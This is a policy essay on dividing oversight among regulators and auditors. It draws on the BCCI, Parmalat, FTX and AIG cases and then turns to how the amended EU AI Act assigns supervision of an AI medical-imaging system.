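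A default owner would have helped here, because somebody would have had to supervise the parent while the lawyers argued. But it might not have exposed the fraud, because an inspector who checks whether a company screens its customers for criminals does not necessarily check whether the company's cash exists. The auditors were responsible for checking the cash, and they failed in other ways.

In *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin*, Jakubeit (2021) argued that the EU should unify its supervision of capital markets. The EU has since created an anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, which is due to supervise selected financial firms directly from 2028. There is no evidence yet on how well it will work, and somebody will still have to decide which companies count as financial.

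### American supervisors and banks' own auditors

American bank supervisors are now relying more on banks' internal auditors, the employees who check whether other departments follow the rules and control their risks. The Fed's new operating principles let its examiners rely on this work if the audit department is rated "satisfactory", according to Forvis Mazars' *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025).

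Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported in March that the three main federal bank supervisors were narrowing their work and cutting staff at the same time. Regulators and risk professionals worried that the supervisors might come to depend too heavily on internal auditors, who might then face more pressure from the departments they audit. This is plausible, because a critical audit has more serious consequences for a bank if the supervisor will adopt its findings. So far, there is no known case of a risk being missed as a result.

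A supervisor can sensibly rely on an internal audit when the auditors have tested the risk in question. A satisfactory rating for the whole audit department is weaker evidence, since good auditors may not have examined a particular business or may not have received the information they needed. AIG admitted in its 2007 accounts that its Financial Products unit had not promptly shared information about the value of its swaps with the group's risk controllers. A supervisor who relied on those controllers would have lacked the same information.

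There is better evidence for making *external* auditors report to supervisors. *Economic Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Reporting to Bank Supervisors* (Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the European Central Bank and all 28 national bank regulators in the EU about how far each country required this. It compared countries and years with stricter and looser requirements and found that reporting made banks less risky. Governments did not adopt the rules at random, so other reforms may explain part of the difference. The rules also added to the information supervisors already had, so the finding doesn't justify replacing examiners with auditors.

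The Gujarat experiment suggests an inexpensive precaution. Examiners could repeat a random sample of each bank's internal audits, including some at banks with satisfactory ratings, and stop relying on the audits where the results differ.

### Matching the division to the risk

Each way of dividing supervision suits some risks better than others.

| Division | Suits | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
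| By type of firm | Risks shared by firms that do one kind of business | A company that fits no category, such as Wirecard's parent |
| By legal entity | Whether one company can pay its own debts | The same bet in two companies, such as AIG's on mortgages |
| By purpose | Risks where aims conflict, such as an overpriced loan that strengthens the bank but harms the customer | Faults that concern both bodies, such as reckless mortgage lending |
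| Lead supervisor for the group | Guarantees, shared cash and other links between companies | Businesses that the lead does not understand |

Supervision by legal entity had some success at AIG. State regulators could do nothing about the swaps, but they restricted how much cash the insurers could pass to their parent, which helped protect policyholders when the parent was desperate for money.

Linked companies need a lead supervisor, but a lead without expertise can be worse than none. Suppose two agencies each have an independent 30% chance of catching a dangerous trade, so together they catch 51% of such trades. A government then appoints a lead that catches only 20%. If the other two work as hard as before, the total rises to about 61%. But if they leave the matter to the lead and each catches only 10%, the total falls to 35%. The lead would have to catch about 40% by itself to make up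 the difference.

AIG shows how a risk can be missed when one supervisor relies on another, although it does not prove that this reliance was the cause. European supervisors deferred to the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), but they might well have missed the danger too. Large banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch also trusted the high credit ratings on the mortgage debt.

Finn recommended that a group's lead supervisor should specialise in its main business. That would have given AIG an insurance expert instead of a savings-bank examiner, which would have been better but might not have been enough, because the swaps were a small and unusual part of the company. The lead also needs access to specialists in any business that could make the group fail, even one that earns little of its revenue. Before other supervisors rely on the lead, they could ask to see its latest examination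 of that business. If the French regulator had asked in January 2007, it would have found that the OTS had no detailed review of the swaps.

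## Dividing one audit among several auditors

Accounting firms have long had to decide how far to rely on one another. A multinational may own hundreds of companies in dozens of countries, and no single office can audit them all.

### What an audit promises

A financial audit ends with an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture under a stated set of accounting rules. The auditor offers *reasonable assurance* (high confidence, but not certainty) that the accounts contain no *material* misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them.

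For a group of companies, the audit opinion covers the consolidated accounts, which combine all the subsidiaries as if they were one business. Debts between companies in the group cancel out if both sides record them. But if a group's Dutch company records a $100 million loan to its Cayman company, and the Cayman company records no debt, the consolidated accounts show a $100 million asset that may not exist. Each company's books can look orderly on their own, so someone has to compare them.

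Firms can share an audit in three ways. Most often, a lead auditor uses other firms' work and takes responsibility for the whole opinion. In the United States, the lead auditor may instead divide responsibility by naming another firm in its report and stating how much of the corporate group that firm audited. The other firm is then responsible for its own part. In a *joint audit*, two firms split the work, review each other's work and sign one opinion, for which both are responsible.

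### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banks beneath it, one in Luxembourg and the other in Grand Cayman. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, while Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. *The BCCI Affair* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), a report to the US Senate's foreign relations committee, found that neither firm had the right to audit the whole business, and called this split a significant means of hiding fraud in the bank's early years. Neither auditor objected to the split for more than a decade.

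BCCI's chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, told the Senate that anyone who saw only one side of a debt between two group companies could get "half a picture". The bank also used money from ICIC, a related group in the Cayman Islands, to hide its losses. No auditor had to check whether money moving between the Luxembourg bank, the Cayman bank and ICIC appeared correctly in all three sets of books. BCCI's managers paid much less attention to the boundaries between companies than the auditors did. According to *BCCI's Criminality*, a chapter of the Senate report, the liquidators concluded that the group had largely run itself as a single entity, without clearly identifying which company was responsible for a transaction.

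BCCI had split its supervisors in much the same way. *The Regulators*, another chapter, explains that the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore a matter for Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but that neither regulated it.

In 1985 BCCI's treasury department, which was in Price Waterhouse's half of the audit, ran up an apparent loss of about $500 million, roughly the bank's entire capital. Ernst & Whinney, the other auditor, first heard of it in February 1986. That May it threatened to resign unless BCCI gave it the whole audit and improved the bank's management and record-keeping. Ernst & Whinney later left, and from 1987 Price Waterhouse audited the entire group.

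Splitting the audit probably made the fraud easier to hide at first, but the fraud continued for three more years under a single auditor with access to both halves. Price Waterhouse had complained for years about missing loan documents, but it approved the accounts for 1987, 1988 and 1989. It took its concerns to the Bank of England only in early 1990, and regulators closed BCCI in July 1991. The firm said the bank had deceived it by colluding with customers to forge documents. Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006) reports that a disciplinary body later fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, with £825,000 in costs, because the accounts for those three years had not properly disclosed the relationship with ICIC.

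Even when BCCI had a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, that firm was a network of separate partnerships. Kerry and Brown found no evidence that the British partnership had told its American affiliate that BCCI secretly owned an American bank, First American. The American partnership audited BCCI's US branches diligently but learned little about what the bank was really doing.

The courts never settled what Ernst & Whinney was responsible for. BCCI's liquidators argued that the firm, as the holding company's auditor, also owed a duty to the Cayman bank that Price Waterhouse audited (Accountancy Age, *E&Y answers claim*). A judge threw out the claim in 1997, but the Court of Appeal revived it the next year, ruling that an auditor's duty could extend to a second bank with its own auditors (*Bank of Credit and Commerce International (Overseas) Limited v Price Waterhouse*). The firm, by then part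 of Ernst & Young, told The Independent that the court had not found that it actually owed such a duty.

The case ended in a settlement. Price Waterhouse paid $95 million, Ernst & Young $30 million and the government of Abu Dhabi $70 million, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *BCCI payout*. The total was about 2% of what the liquidators had originally claimed (Accountancy Age's *Insolvency*).

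### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, had to change its auditor in 1999 because Italian law limited an auditor to nine years. A new auditor might have noticed what the old one had missed. *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2009), an American court opinion, sets out investors' allegations that Parmalat and the Italian firm of its old auditor, Grant Thornton, moved fictitious transactions into Bonlat, a new Cayman company that Grant Thornton would continue to audit. One of these transactions was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba for $620 million.

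Deloitte became the Parmalat group's auditor. At the end of 2002, Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat supposedly held €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) at Bank of America in New York. Bonlat's auditors had accepted a forged letter confirming the balance, which was then included in the group's accounts, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint (*Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*). The balance made up roughly two-fifths of the €10 billion in assets that Parmalat reported.

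*Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) concludes that Deloitte never asked Grant Thornton how it had checked that the cash existed. The fraud emerged in December 2003, after Parmalat failed to repay a bond. Consob, the Italian market regulator, asked Grant Thornton to investigate the account, and Bank of America replied that the letter was a forgery. Parmalat was bankrupt within weeks. It had reportedly understated its debts by nearly $10 billion.

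Deloitte maintained that Italian law required it to audit only 51% of Parmalat's assets, and that Bonlat was in the other 49%, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor raised Parmalat concerns in 2001*. Ferrarini and Giudici disagree, because Italian auditing standards already reflected the international ones, and in October 1999 a Milan court had ruled that a group's main auditor must check the procedures another auditor followed and have access to its documents. They think the rules were strict enough but hardly anyone enforced them.

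Parmalat's new managers sued Deloitte for taking Grant Thornton's word about the money. If they are right, Deloitte was responsible for establishing whether the cash existed but treated that as Grant Thornton's job. Grant Thornton had accepted the job, but prosecutors accused two of its partners of helping to set up the scheme. Deloitte called the suit unjustified, according to The Independent's *Parmalat sues former auditors for $10bn*.

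One of Deloitte's Brazilian auditors reportedly raised concerns about Parmalat with Deloitte's Italian office in March 2001 and again in 2002. Deloitte eventually challenged part of the accounts in 2003, when it declined to vouch for the value of a €497 million investment fund. This added to the pressure on Parmalat, but it came more than four years after Deloitte took over the audit.

### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had two auditors, as Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* notes. Prager Metis audited the international business, FTX Trading, and Armanino audited the American exchange. Neither audited Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled. Alameda took billions of dollars of FTX customers' money, and John Ray, who ran FTX during its bankruptcy, told the court that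 Alameda's accounts were unaudited. No auditor had to check whether the two exchanges and Alameda together held enough to repay the customers.

A combined audit might have raised that question, but Prager Metis already had reason to ask about Alameda because an auditor has to examine a client's dealings with companies under the same control. SEC (2024) alleged that the firm failed to understand the extra risk Alameda created, partly because it had not properly considered whether it had the skills and staff for the job. Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000 over the FTX audits. The rest of its $1.95 million settlement concerned conflicts of interest in more than 200 other engagements.

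Francis Decker, the partner who led the audits, signed off on reports in July 2021 and April 2022, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026). In April 2026 he accepted a two-year suspension (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over ‘Negligent’ Work* (2026)). Neither he nor the firm admitted the SEC's findings.

FTX is weak evidence against dividing an audit. If the SEC is right, the main failure was that an auditor took on a client it did not understand, and that auditor might have missed the problem even if it had audited all the books.

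### What the current rules require

A revised version of ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023. The lead auditor is responsible for the whole opinion and may not pass any of that responsibility to another firm. The lead auditor must also look for risks throughout the group, whereas the previous version required a focus on significant subsidiaries.

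American standards for listed companies allow a lead auditor either to supervise another audit firm's work or to divide responsibility with that firm. Under AS 1201, a lead auditor that supervises another firm must tell it about the relevant risks in writing, review its planned procedures and decide which of its working papers to examine. AS 1206 applies when the lead auditor divides responsibility. These rules took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. Private companies, such as FTX when it operated, come under a separate American standard, the revised version of which applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2026.

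The table matches the main requirements to what went wrong at BCCI and Parmalat.

| Requirement | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| The lead answers for the whole opinion and looks for risks anywhere in the group (ISA 600) | Deloitte treated Bonlat as outside its share of Parmalat |
| The lead decides whether to examine another auditor's working papers (ISA 600, AS 1201) | Deloitte did not ask how Grant Thornton had checked the cash |
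| If managers block access and the lead cannot get enough evidence another way, it may not give a clean opinion (ISA 600) | BCCI allowed neither auditor to examine the whole bank |
| The lead tells the other auditors which related companies it knows of, and asks them to report any others (ISA 600) | BCCI moved money through ICIC |
| The lead tests how the group's accounts were combined (ISA 600, AS 1206) | Each of BCCI's auditors saw one side of debts between the two halves |
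| A lead that divides responsibility names the other firm and states how much it audited (AS 1206) | Parmalat's old auditor still vouched for most of its cash |

Under the American rules, a lead auditor that divides responsibility should also ordinarily audit at least half of the company's assets or revenues. Deloitte audited 51% of Parmalat's assets, which would have just met this threshold. The threshold stops a firm from signing the opinion on a group it has barely examined, but fraud can still be in the part that other firms audit.

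Disclosing which firm audited a subsidiary has a similar weakness. An investor who learned that Grant Thornton had audited Bonlat would have known whom to ask about the cash, but not whether it existed. Dividing responsibility is safest when the other firm is competent and honest, which readers of the accounts can't easily judge.

Better rules might not have saved Parmalat. If Ferrarini and Giudici are right, Deloitte already had a duty to check Grant Thornton's work. BCCI is a better argument for the current rules, because its auditors had accepted an arrangement that prevented either from seeing everything.

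### Do two signatures help?

In a joint audit, both firms answer for the whole group, which seems to avoid the trouble at BCCI, but they can still free-ride on each other. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye, 2014) models this free-riding and finds that pairing a large firm with a small one can produce weaker evidence than using the large firm alone.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the auditors split equally the cost of any losses that their audit fails to prevent. Once they have gathered *E* units of evidence together, a little more prevents losses at a rate of 10 − *E* per unit. Each firm's cost of gathering more evidence rises with the amount it has gathered. After gathering *e* units, a large firm pays *e* per unit for the next bit, while a less efficient small firm pays 3*e*.

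A large firm working alone stops at five units, where *e* = 10 − *e*. In a joint audit, each firm saves only half of the losses it prevents, so it stops when its own cost reaches (10 − *E*)/2.

| Auditors | Units gathered by each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 5 | 5 |
| Two large firms | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| One large and one small firm | 3 and 1 | 4 |

Two large firms do as well as one because each has half the work and finds it easier. In the mixed pair, the large firm cuts back and the small firm cannot make up the difference. If the large firm had to pay for all the losses, it would go back to gathering five units of evidence, even with a small partner that did nothing. But the example assumes that both firms find the same kind of evidence. If the small firm knew of a risk the large one had never considered, its one unit could be worth more than the two the large firm dropped.

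Deng and colleagues also point out that a company with two auditors can side with the more lenient one when they disagree. That could weaken an audit even if both firms worked hard.

France and Denmark have tried joint audits on a large scale, and France has required them for listed companies since 1966. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) compared the abnormal accruals of French companies that used different kinds of auditors. Abnormal accruals are the part of the gap between a company's profits and its cash flow that its ordinary business does not explain, and large ones can be a sign that managers have inflated profits. Companies audited by one of the four biggest accounting firms had smaller profit-inflating accruals than companies audited by none of them, and companies audited by two had the smallest.

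That is consistent with the problem the model predicts with small partners. But every company in the comparison had two auditors, so the comparison cannot show whether two are better than one. Well-run companies may also be more likely to hire big firms.

André, Broye and colleagues (2016), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, compared France with Britain and Italy, where companies need only one auditor. French companies paid higher audit fees, with no clear sign that their audits were better. Such comparisons are difficult because countries also differ in wages, how strictly they enforce accounting rules and how easily investors can sue an auditor. Any of these could affect both the fee and the auditor's effort.

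Denmark abolished its joint-audit requirement for listed companies in 2005, after 75 years, which allows a comparison within one country. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found no clear effect on audit quality. *Leaving a Joint Audit System* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that companies switching to one auditor paid lower fees in the short term, but only if one of their two auditors had previously done most of the work. The saving may therefore have come partly from bargaining, since the dominant auditor had a strong reason to offer a discount to keep the client.

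The Danish comparison has its own problems. Listed companies across the European Union switched to international accounting rules in the same year, which changed the accounts that researchers were measuring. Danish companies also chose whether to drop an auditor, and those that did may have had simpler accounts.

Abnormal accruals are also a poor guide to frauds like Parmalat's. If a company invents cash to match its invented profits, the gap between the two can look normal. These studies could therefore miss a benefit of joint audits that appears only in rare, enormous frauds. The existing evidence gives little reason to make joint audits compulsory, especially when the second firm is weak, but it does not show that they are useless.

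### Rules for other kinds of audit

In any audit divided among several auditors, one of them should sign for the whole. The signatory has to be a body that a court or regulator can hold to account. An international brand may not qualify, as Price Waterhouse's separate partnerships showed. Kaplan's opinion describes a similar arrangement at Deloitte, whose member firms used a common name to look like one organisation while its website stressed that they were legally separate. Like any owner of a risk, the signatory can use other firms' results but is still responsible for what those firms miss.

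A named person should also be responsible for each link between the parts. When Ernst & Whinney left BCCI, it was auditing 12 subsidiaries and affiliates and Price Waterhouse was auditing 19. Those 31 companies form 465 possible pairs, and in 228 of them, almost half, the two companies had different auditors. If one firm had audited 28 companies and the other three, only 84 pairs would have had different auditors. Not every pair did business together, but an even split still leaves many pairs in which each auditor might see only half of a transaction.

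In the hospital's X-ray software, neither the device assessor nor the model's supervisor was assigned to test the link between the image archive and the model. A joint plan should have named which of them would do it.

The signatory also needs to see the evidence behind the other auditors' conclusions, and sometimes to check it with the original source. Both a summary from Grant Thornton and the forged letter in its files would have indicated that Bonlat had the money. Deloitte could only have verified this with a reply from Bank of America itself. The contract should give the signatory this access before work begins, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to grant it later.

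Finally, the audit report should list what nobody examined, and why. Investors who read that no firm had audited Alameda, although it traded heavily on FTX and had the same owner, would have had an obvious question to ask. The list should name particular businesses or tests, because a general warning that the audit "has limitations" would not have led anyone to look at Alameda.

These rules help with AI audits, but AI auditors lack some of what financial auditors rely on. Accountants have settled rules for what counts as a sale or a debt, and a bank or customer often holds a matching record that an auditor can check. Accounting errors are also measured in money, so a lead auditor can add up the errors from every subsidiary and decide whether the total matters. AI auditors have no agreed way to add a model's tendency to invent medical findings to its tendency to help hackers, or to say how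 much of either is acceptable. The developer may also change the model a week after the audit, whereas last year's accounts describe a year that is over. Someone who signs for a whole AI audit should therefore state which version of the model the auditors tested, how they tested it and what result they would have counted as a failure.

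## Assigning AI risks to authorities in the European Union

The European Union has divided the oversight of AI by law, whereas accounting firms divide an audit largely by contract. Its AI Act has been taking effect in stages since 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended Act article by article.

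Lawmakers mainly wanted the Omnibus to remove duplicate work and give companies more time. Its preamble discusses overlaps and, for machinery, a possible legal gap. It does not discuss the problem of oversight regimes each assuming the other covers a risk, although some deadlines in the new rules should help prevent it.

### Who supervises what

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A chatbot and a hospital's X-ray software both count as systems. Five kinds of body share the supervision.

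| Body | What it oversees | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models, and some systems built on them (Articles 75 and 88) | Request documents, evaluate a model, request its withdrawal |
| National market surveillance authorities | AI systems already on sale or in use (Article 74) | Demand documents and data, order corrections, withdraw a system |
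| Sectoral regulators | AI in the products or firms they already regulate, such as medical devices and banks | The same, because they normally act as the market surveillance authority there |
| Data protection authorities | Personal data, under separate law; in some countries also AI for policing, borders and courts | Their existing powers, plus access to documents held under the AI Act |
| Notified bodies | Products that need an outside assessment before sale (Article 43) | Refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |

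The AI Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which come under two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. For products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the sector's own. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, they apply only if the sectoral law incorporates them.

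The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. So in December 2026 the X-ray software is mainly subject to device and data-protection law, although the duties on the model's developer already apply.

Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a design that reaches the market before the relevant date only if its maker later changes it significantly. Until then, new units of that design can still be sold without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but software that a firm sells only to private hospitals might avoid the duties for as long as its design stays the same.

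### How the Omnibus handles overlap

Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. National authorities still supervise systems related to Annex I products, AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

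This exclusive power covers the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, but usually not its customers. Suppose an American developer builds a recruitment tool on its own model, and a Spanish employer uses it. The AI Office supervises the developer, and Spain supervises the employer. Once the high-risk duties apply, the developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the developer's legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland, Spain may hear of the incident only from the employer.

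Spanish officials who suspected the developer of breaking the rules could ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the Office would have four months to tell them whether it intended to act and, if not, why. This is slow, but it is safer than an email that goes unanswered, like the one OSHA sent about the Titan submersible. The Act does not say who monitors the risk while Spanish officials wait for a reply.

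Article 2(13) allows the Commission to reduce duplication by limiting specific AI Act requirements for Section A products where sectoral law gives equal or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and the rules may not reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can each object.

This could remove duplication, since device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks. But the comparison under Article 2(13) is between legal requirements, and two laws can both require risk management while their assessors test for different things. If the Commission relied on similar wording, it might remove the rule that would have led an assessor to ask about missing scans. Before removing a rule, the Commission should compare the tests and the faults they find.

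The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital components. Under Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that falls within that law's scope and meets certain conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus's preamble says this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. Article 15 covers attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or altering an image so that the model misreads it. A declaration that covered only passwords and updates would give a regulator no information about protection against these attacks. Article 42(3) doesn't apply to the X-ray software, because the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts medical devices.

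Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private organisations must assess how most Annex III systems could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using them. Article 27(4) reduces the paperwork by now letting them refer to a data-protection assessment they have already made, or copy parts of it. Reusing facts, such as whose data the system uses, is sensible, but reusing judgements about harm is riskier. A benefits office that has assessed whether it may lawfully process claimants' data may not have asked how often the system wrongly rejects claimants.

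Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. This should let device firms obtain the developer's documentation by contract, but only from August 2028.

When one company turns another's general AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to disclose known failures and allow testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may make this change, so a chatbot company could avoid both duties with a sentence in its terms of use.

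### The X-ray software under the amended Act

Suppose the software first goes on sale after 2 August 2028, and its seller rents the model from another company. The AI Office supervises the model's developer. A notified body assesses the software before sale, using the device procedure plus the AI Act's requirements, and the national device regulator oversees it afterwards.

Article 15(4) largely settles who should have tested for a missing scan. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment, and a broken link to the image archive is such a fault. The requirement applies to the finished software, so the notified body has to assess it. The Act's Annex VII lets the notified body demand further tests from the firm, or run its own if the firm's tests are inadequate. The assessor could no longer reasonably leave the question to the model's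 supervisor. But Article 15(4) does not specify the test, so an assessor might test blurred and cropped images but never think to withhold one.

The assessor may also need to know how the model behaves without an image. The developer must document the model's limitations for firms that build on it, and the written agreement should provide for more information. If the device regulator later investigates and can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office for it under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. That article doesn't give notified bodies the same right, so they depend on what the firm can get from the developer, even though they decide whether to certify the software.

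Now suppose one company makes both the model and the software. Article 75 generally puts the AI Office in charge of both, with an exception for Annex I products. The exception applies here because the software is a medical device. The AI Office supervises the model, and the notified body and the device regulator remain responsible for the software. An official at the device regulator who knew the general rule but not the exception could wrongly leave the software to the AI Office.

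Common ownership mainly improves access to information. The regulator can demand documents and test data from the company that built the model, and the company can't blame a supplier for withholding them. If separate companies in one group own the model and the software, they may still need a written agreement. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the negotiations, notes that the new rules on suppliers affect arrangements within a group.

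The result also depends on what the company says its product is for. Suppose it sells only a general chatbot and describes it as unsuitable for medical use, but radiologists start uploading scans to it anyway. The AI Office alone then supervises the chatbot's provider, while national authorities supervise the hospital. The hospital may also have become the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25(1), because it changed the chatbot's purpose. The device regulator could easily miss this use, since nobody has asked it to approve anything. NECC and OceanGate also relied on labels that put them under lighter rules, so a regulator would do well to ask hospitals which tools their doctors use.

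### Three risks and who holds them

The table covers the version with a rented model, as the law should stand from August 2028. The Act does not name owners, so the last column gives the nearest equivalent.

| Risk | Notified body | Device regulator | AI Office | Data protection and equality authorities | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses disease more often in one group of patients | Must assess whether the firm looked for bias in its data and dealt with it (Article 10) | Can demand the data and order corrections | **Empty:** no duty to test diagnoses | Can get documents from the market surveillance authority and ask it to organise a test (Article 77) | Notified body |
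| The developer updates the model after certification and the software gets worse | Must reassess a substantial modification (Article 43(4)), if it learns of one | Can investigate | **Empty:** no duty to tell the device regulator of an update | **Empty** | Nobody until someone reports the change, then the notified body |
| An attacker tampers with the model so that the software hides disease | Must assess resistance to attack (Article 15) | Can investigate and withdraw the software | Oversees the developer's security if the model poses *systemic risk* (Article 55); otherwise **empty** | Can act if the attack affects personal data | Split between the device regulator and the AI Office |

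#### Wrong diagnoses in one group

Responsibility for this risk is the clearest, but evidence of it could be split between two authorities. Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, deaths and injuries from AI medical devices are reported through the device law's own system. For these devices, reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and each country chooses which authority receives them. Ten missed tumours in women might be reported to the device regulator as ten separate injuries, while the authority responsible for discrimination reports receives none.

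The Omnibus makes one useful change, to Article 77, which used to give bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about Annex III systems only. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the amended article no longer has that limit, so an equality authority could ask for documents about a medical device. However, a hospital using the device does not have to assess its software's effect on fundamental rights, because Article 27 still covers only Annex III systems.

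#### A change in the model

An update counts as a *substantial modification* if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Someone therefore has to test the updated software to find out whether it needs a new assessment, a circular problem similar to the one the FDIC faced with Washington Mutual's loan files.

A simple retest could easily miss the problem. Suppose the software finds 90% of pneumonias. After an update it still finds 90% in adults but only 80% in children, who make up one in 20 pneumonia patients. The overall rate falls to 89.5%. On a fresh set of 400 X-rays showing pneumonia, the firm would expect 358 correct findings instead of 360, and chance often moves that count by six. The set would include only about 20 children, too few to show the fall. With 200 X-rays of children with pneumonia, the expected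 count would drop from 180 to 160, and the firm would be very likely to notice.

The notified body can find such a change for itself only through the periodic audits described in Annex VII, which the amended Article 43(3) brings in. It may run extra tests during these audits, but an annual audit could come many months after the update.

#### A security breach

Responsibility for a breach depends on how the attacker got in. The notified body and the device regulator deal with weaknesses in the firm's software. If the attacker entered through the developer's servers, the AI Office is responsible only when the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its rules for developers of smaller models include no security duty, although other cybersecurity laws may apply. The data protection authority would look into exposed patient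 records but would not normally test whether the software still finds tumours.

The device regulator would be a good choice to take responsibility for both the model change and the breach. It can withdraw the software and, unlike the notified body, get information about the model through the AI Office. The AI Office could agree to tell the regulator when it learns that a model used in certified devices has changed or been attacked. The Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but no such rule covers ordinary updates.

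### The dispute over machinery

The Omnibus changes the rules most for machinery, which includes industrial robots. It moves the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machines. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A&O Shearman reports that Parliament had proposed moving every product in Section A, including medical devices, but the final deal moved only machinery.

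The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its summary of the adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), explains that machines need only follow sectoral safety rules, "while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety". Trade unionists object that this leaves safeguards unsettled until 2028. Lawmakers answer that the sectoral law must provide equivalent protection.

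The trade unionists are right about the wait, though makers of medical devices face the same date. Those makers can already read the requirements they will have to meet, while the Commission still has to write the ones for machines. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council rejects its draft, the AI Act's own requirements do not automatically return, which would leave a legal gap. Existing machinery law still applies in the meantime, so a regulator can act against a dangerous robot.

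The promise of equivalent protection also covers only part of the AI Act. The Commission has to carry over the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Unless another law requires such notice, a factory robot could therefore meet the new safety rules without anyone telling the workers that it is a high-risk AI system.

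Raposo, another critic, argues that the reform mainly provided more time. The dates support this view. The Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the product duties by a year, and much of its simplification depends on rules and guidance that the Commission has yet to produce. The reform also had a more immediate effect, since the AI Office gained new responsibilities within days. The extra time will be useful if authorities use it to hire people and develop tests. The delay also has a drawback, because every design that reaches the market before the new dates can benefit from the exemption in Article 111.

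### Staff, assessors and evidence

The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus's preamble that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up national authorities. It gave these delays as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money and permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. Countries must report to the Commission on these resources every two years. National authorities can also consult the Commission's panel of scientific experts, though they may have to pay. The AI Office is supposed to receive adequate resources too, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law does not guarantee it any particular sum. The Office can hire outside experts and recover the cost of investigations from companies that have broken the rules.

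Notified bodies could become a bottleneck. Those already approved under laws such as the device regulation may temporarily assess AI requirements, provided an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Under the preamble, their temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article gives only the application deadline. If the preamble is right, a body whose application was still pending in February 2028 would have to stop assessing AI requirements just as device firms were trying to get certificates before August. Article 117 is a discouraging precedent, because almost three years after it took effect, fewer than half of the notified bodies had experience of giving opinions on injectors.

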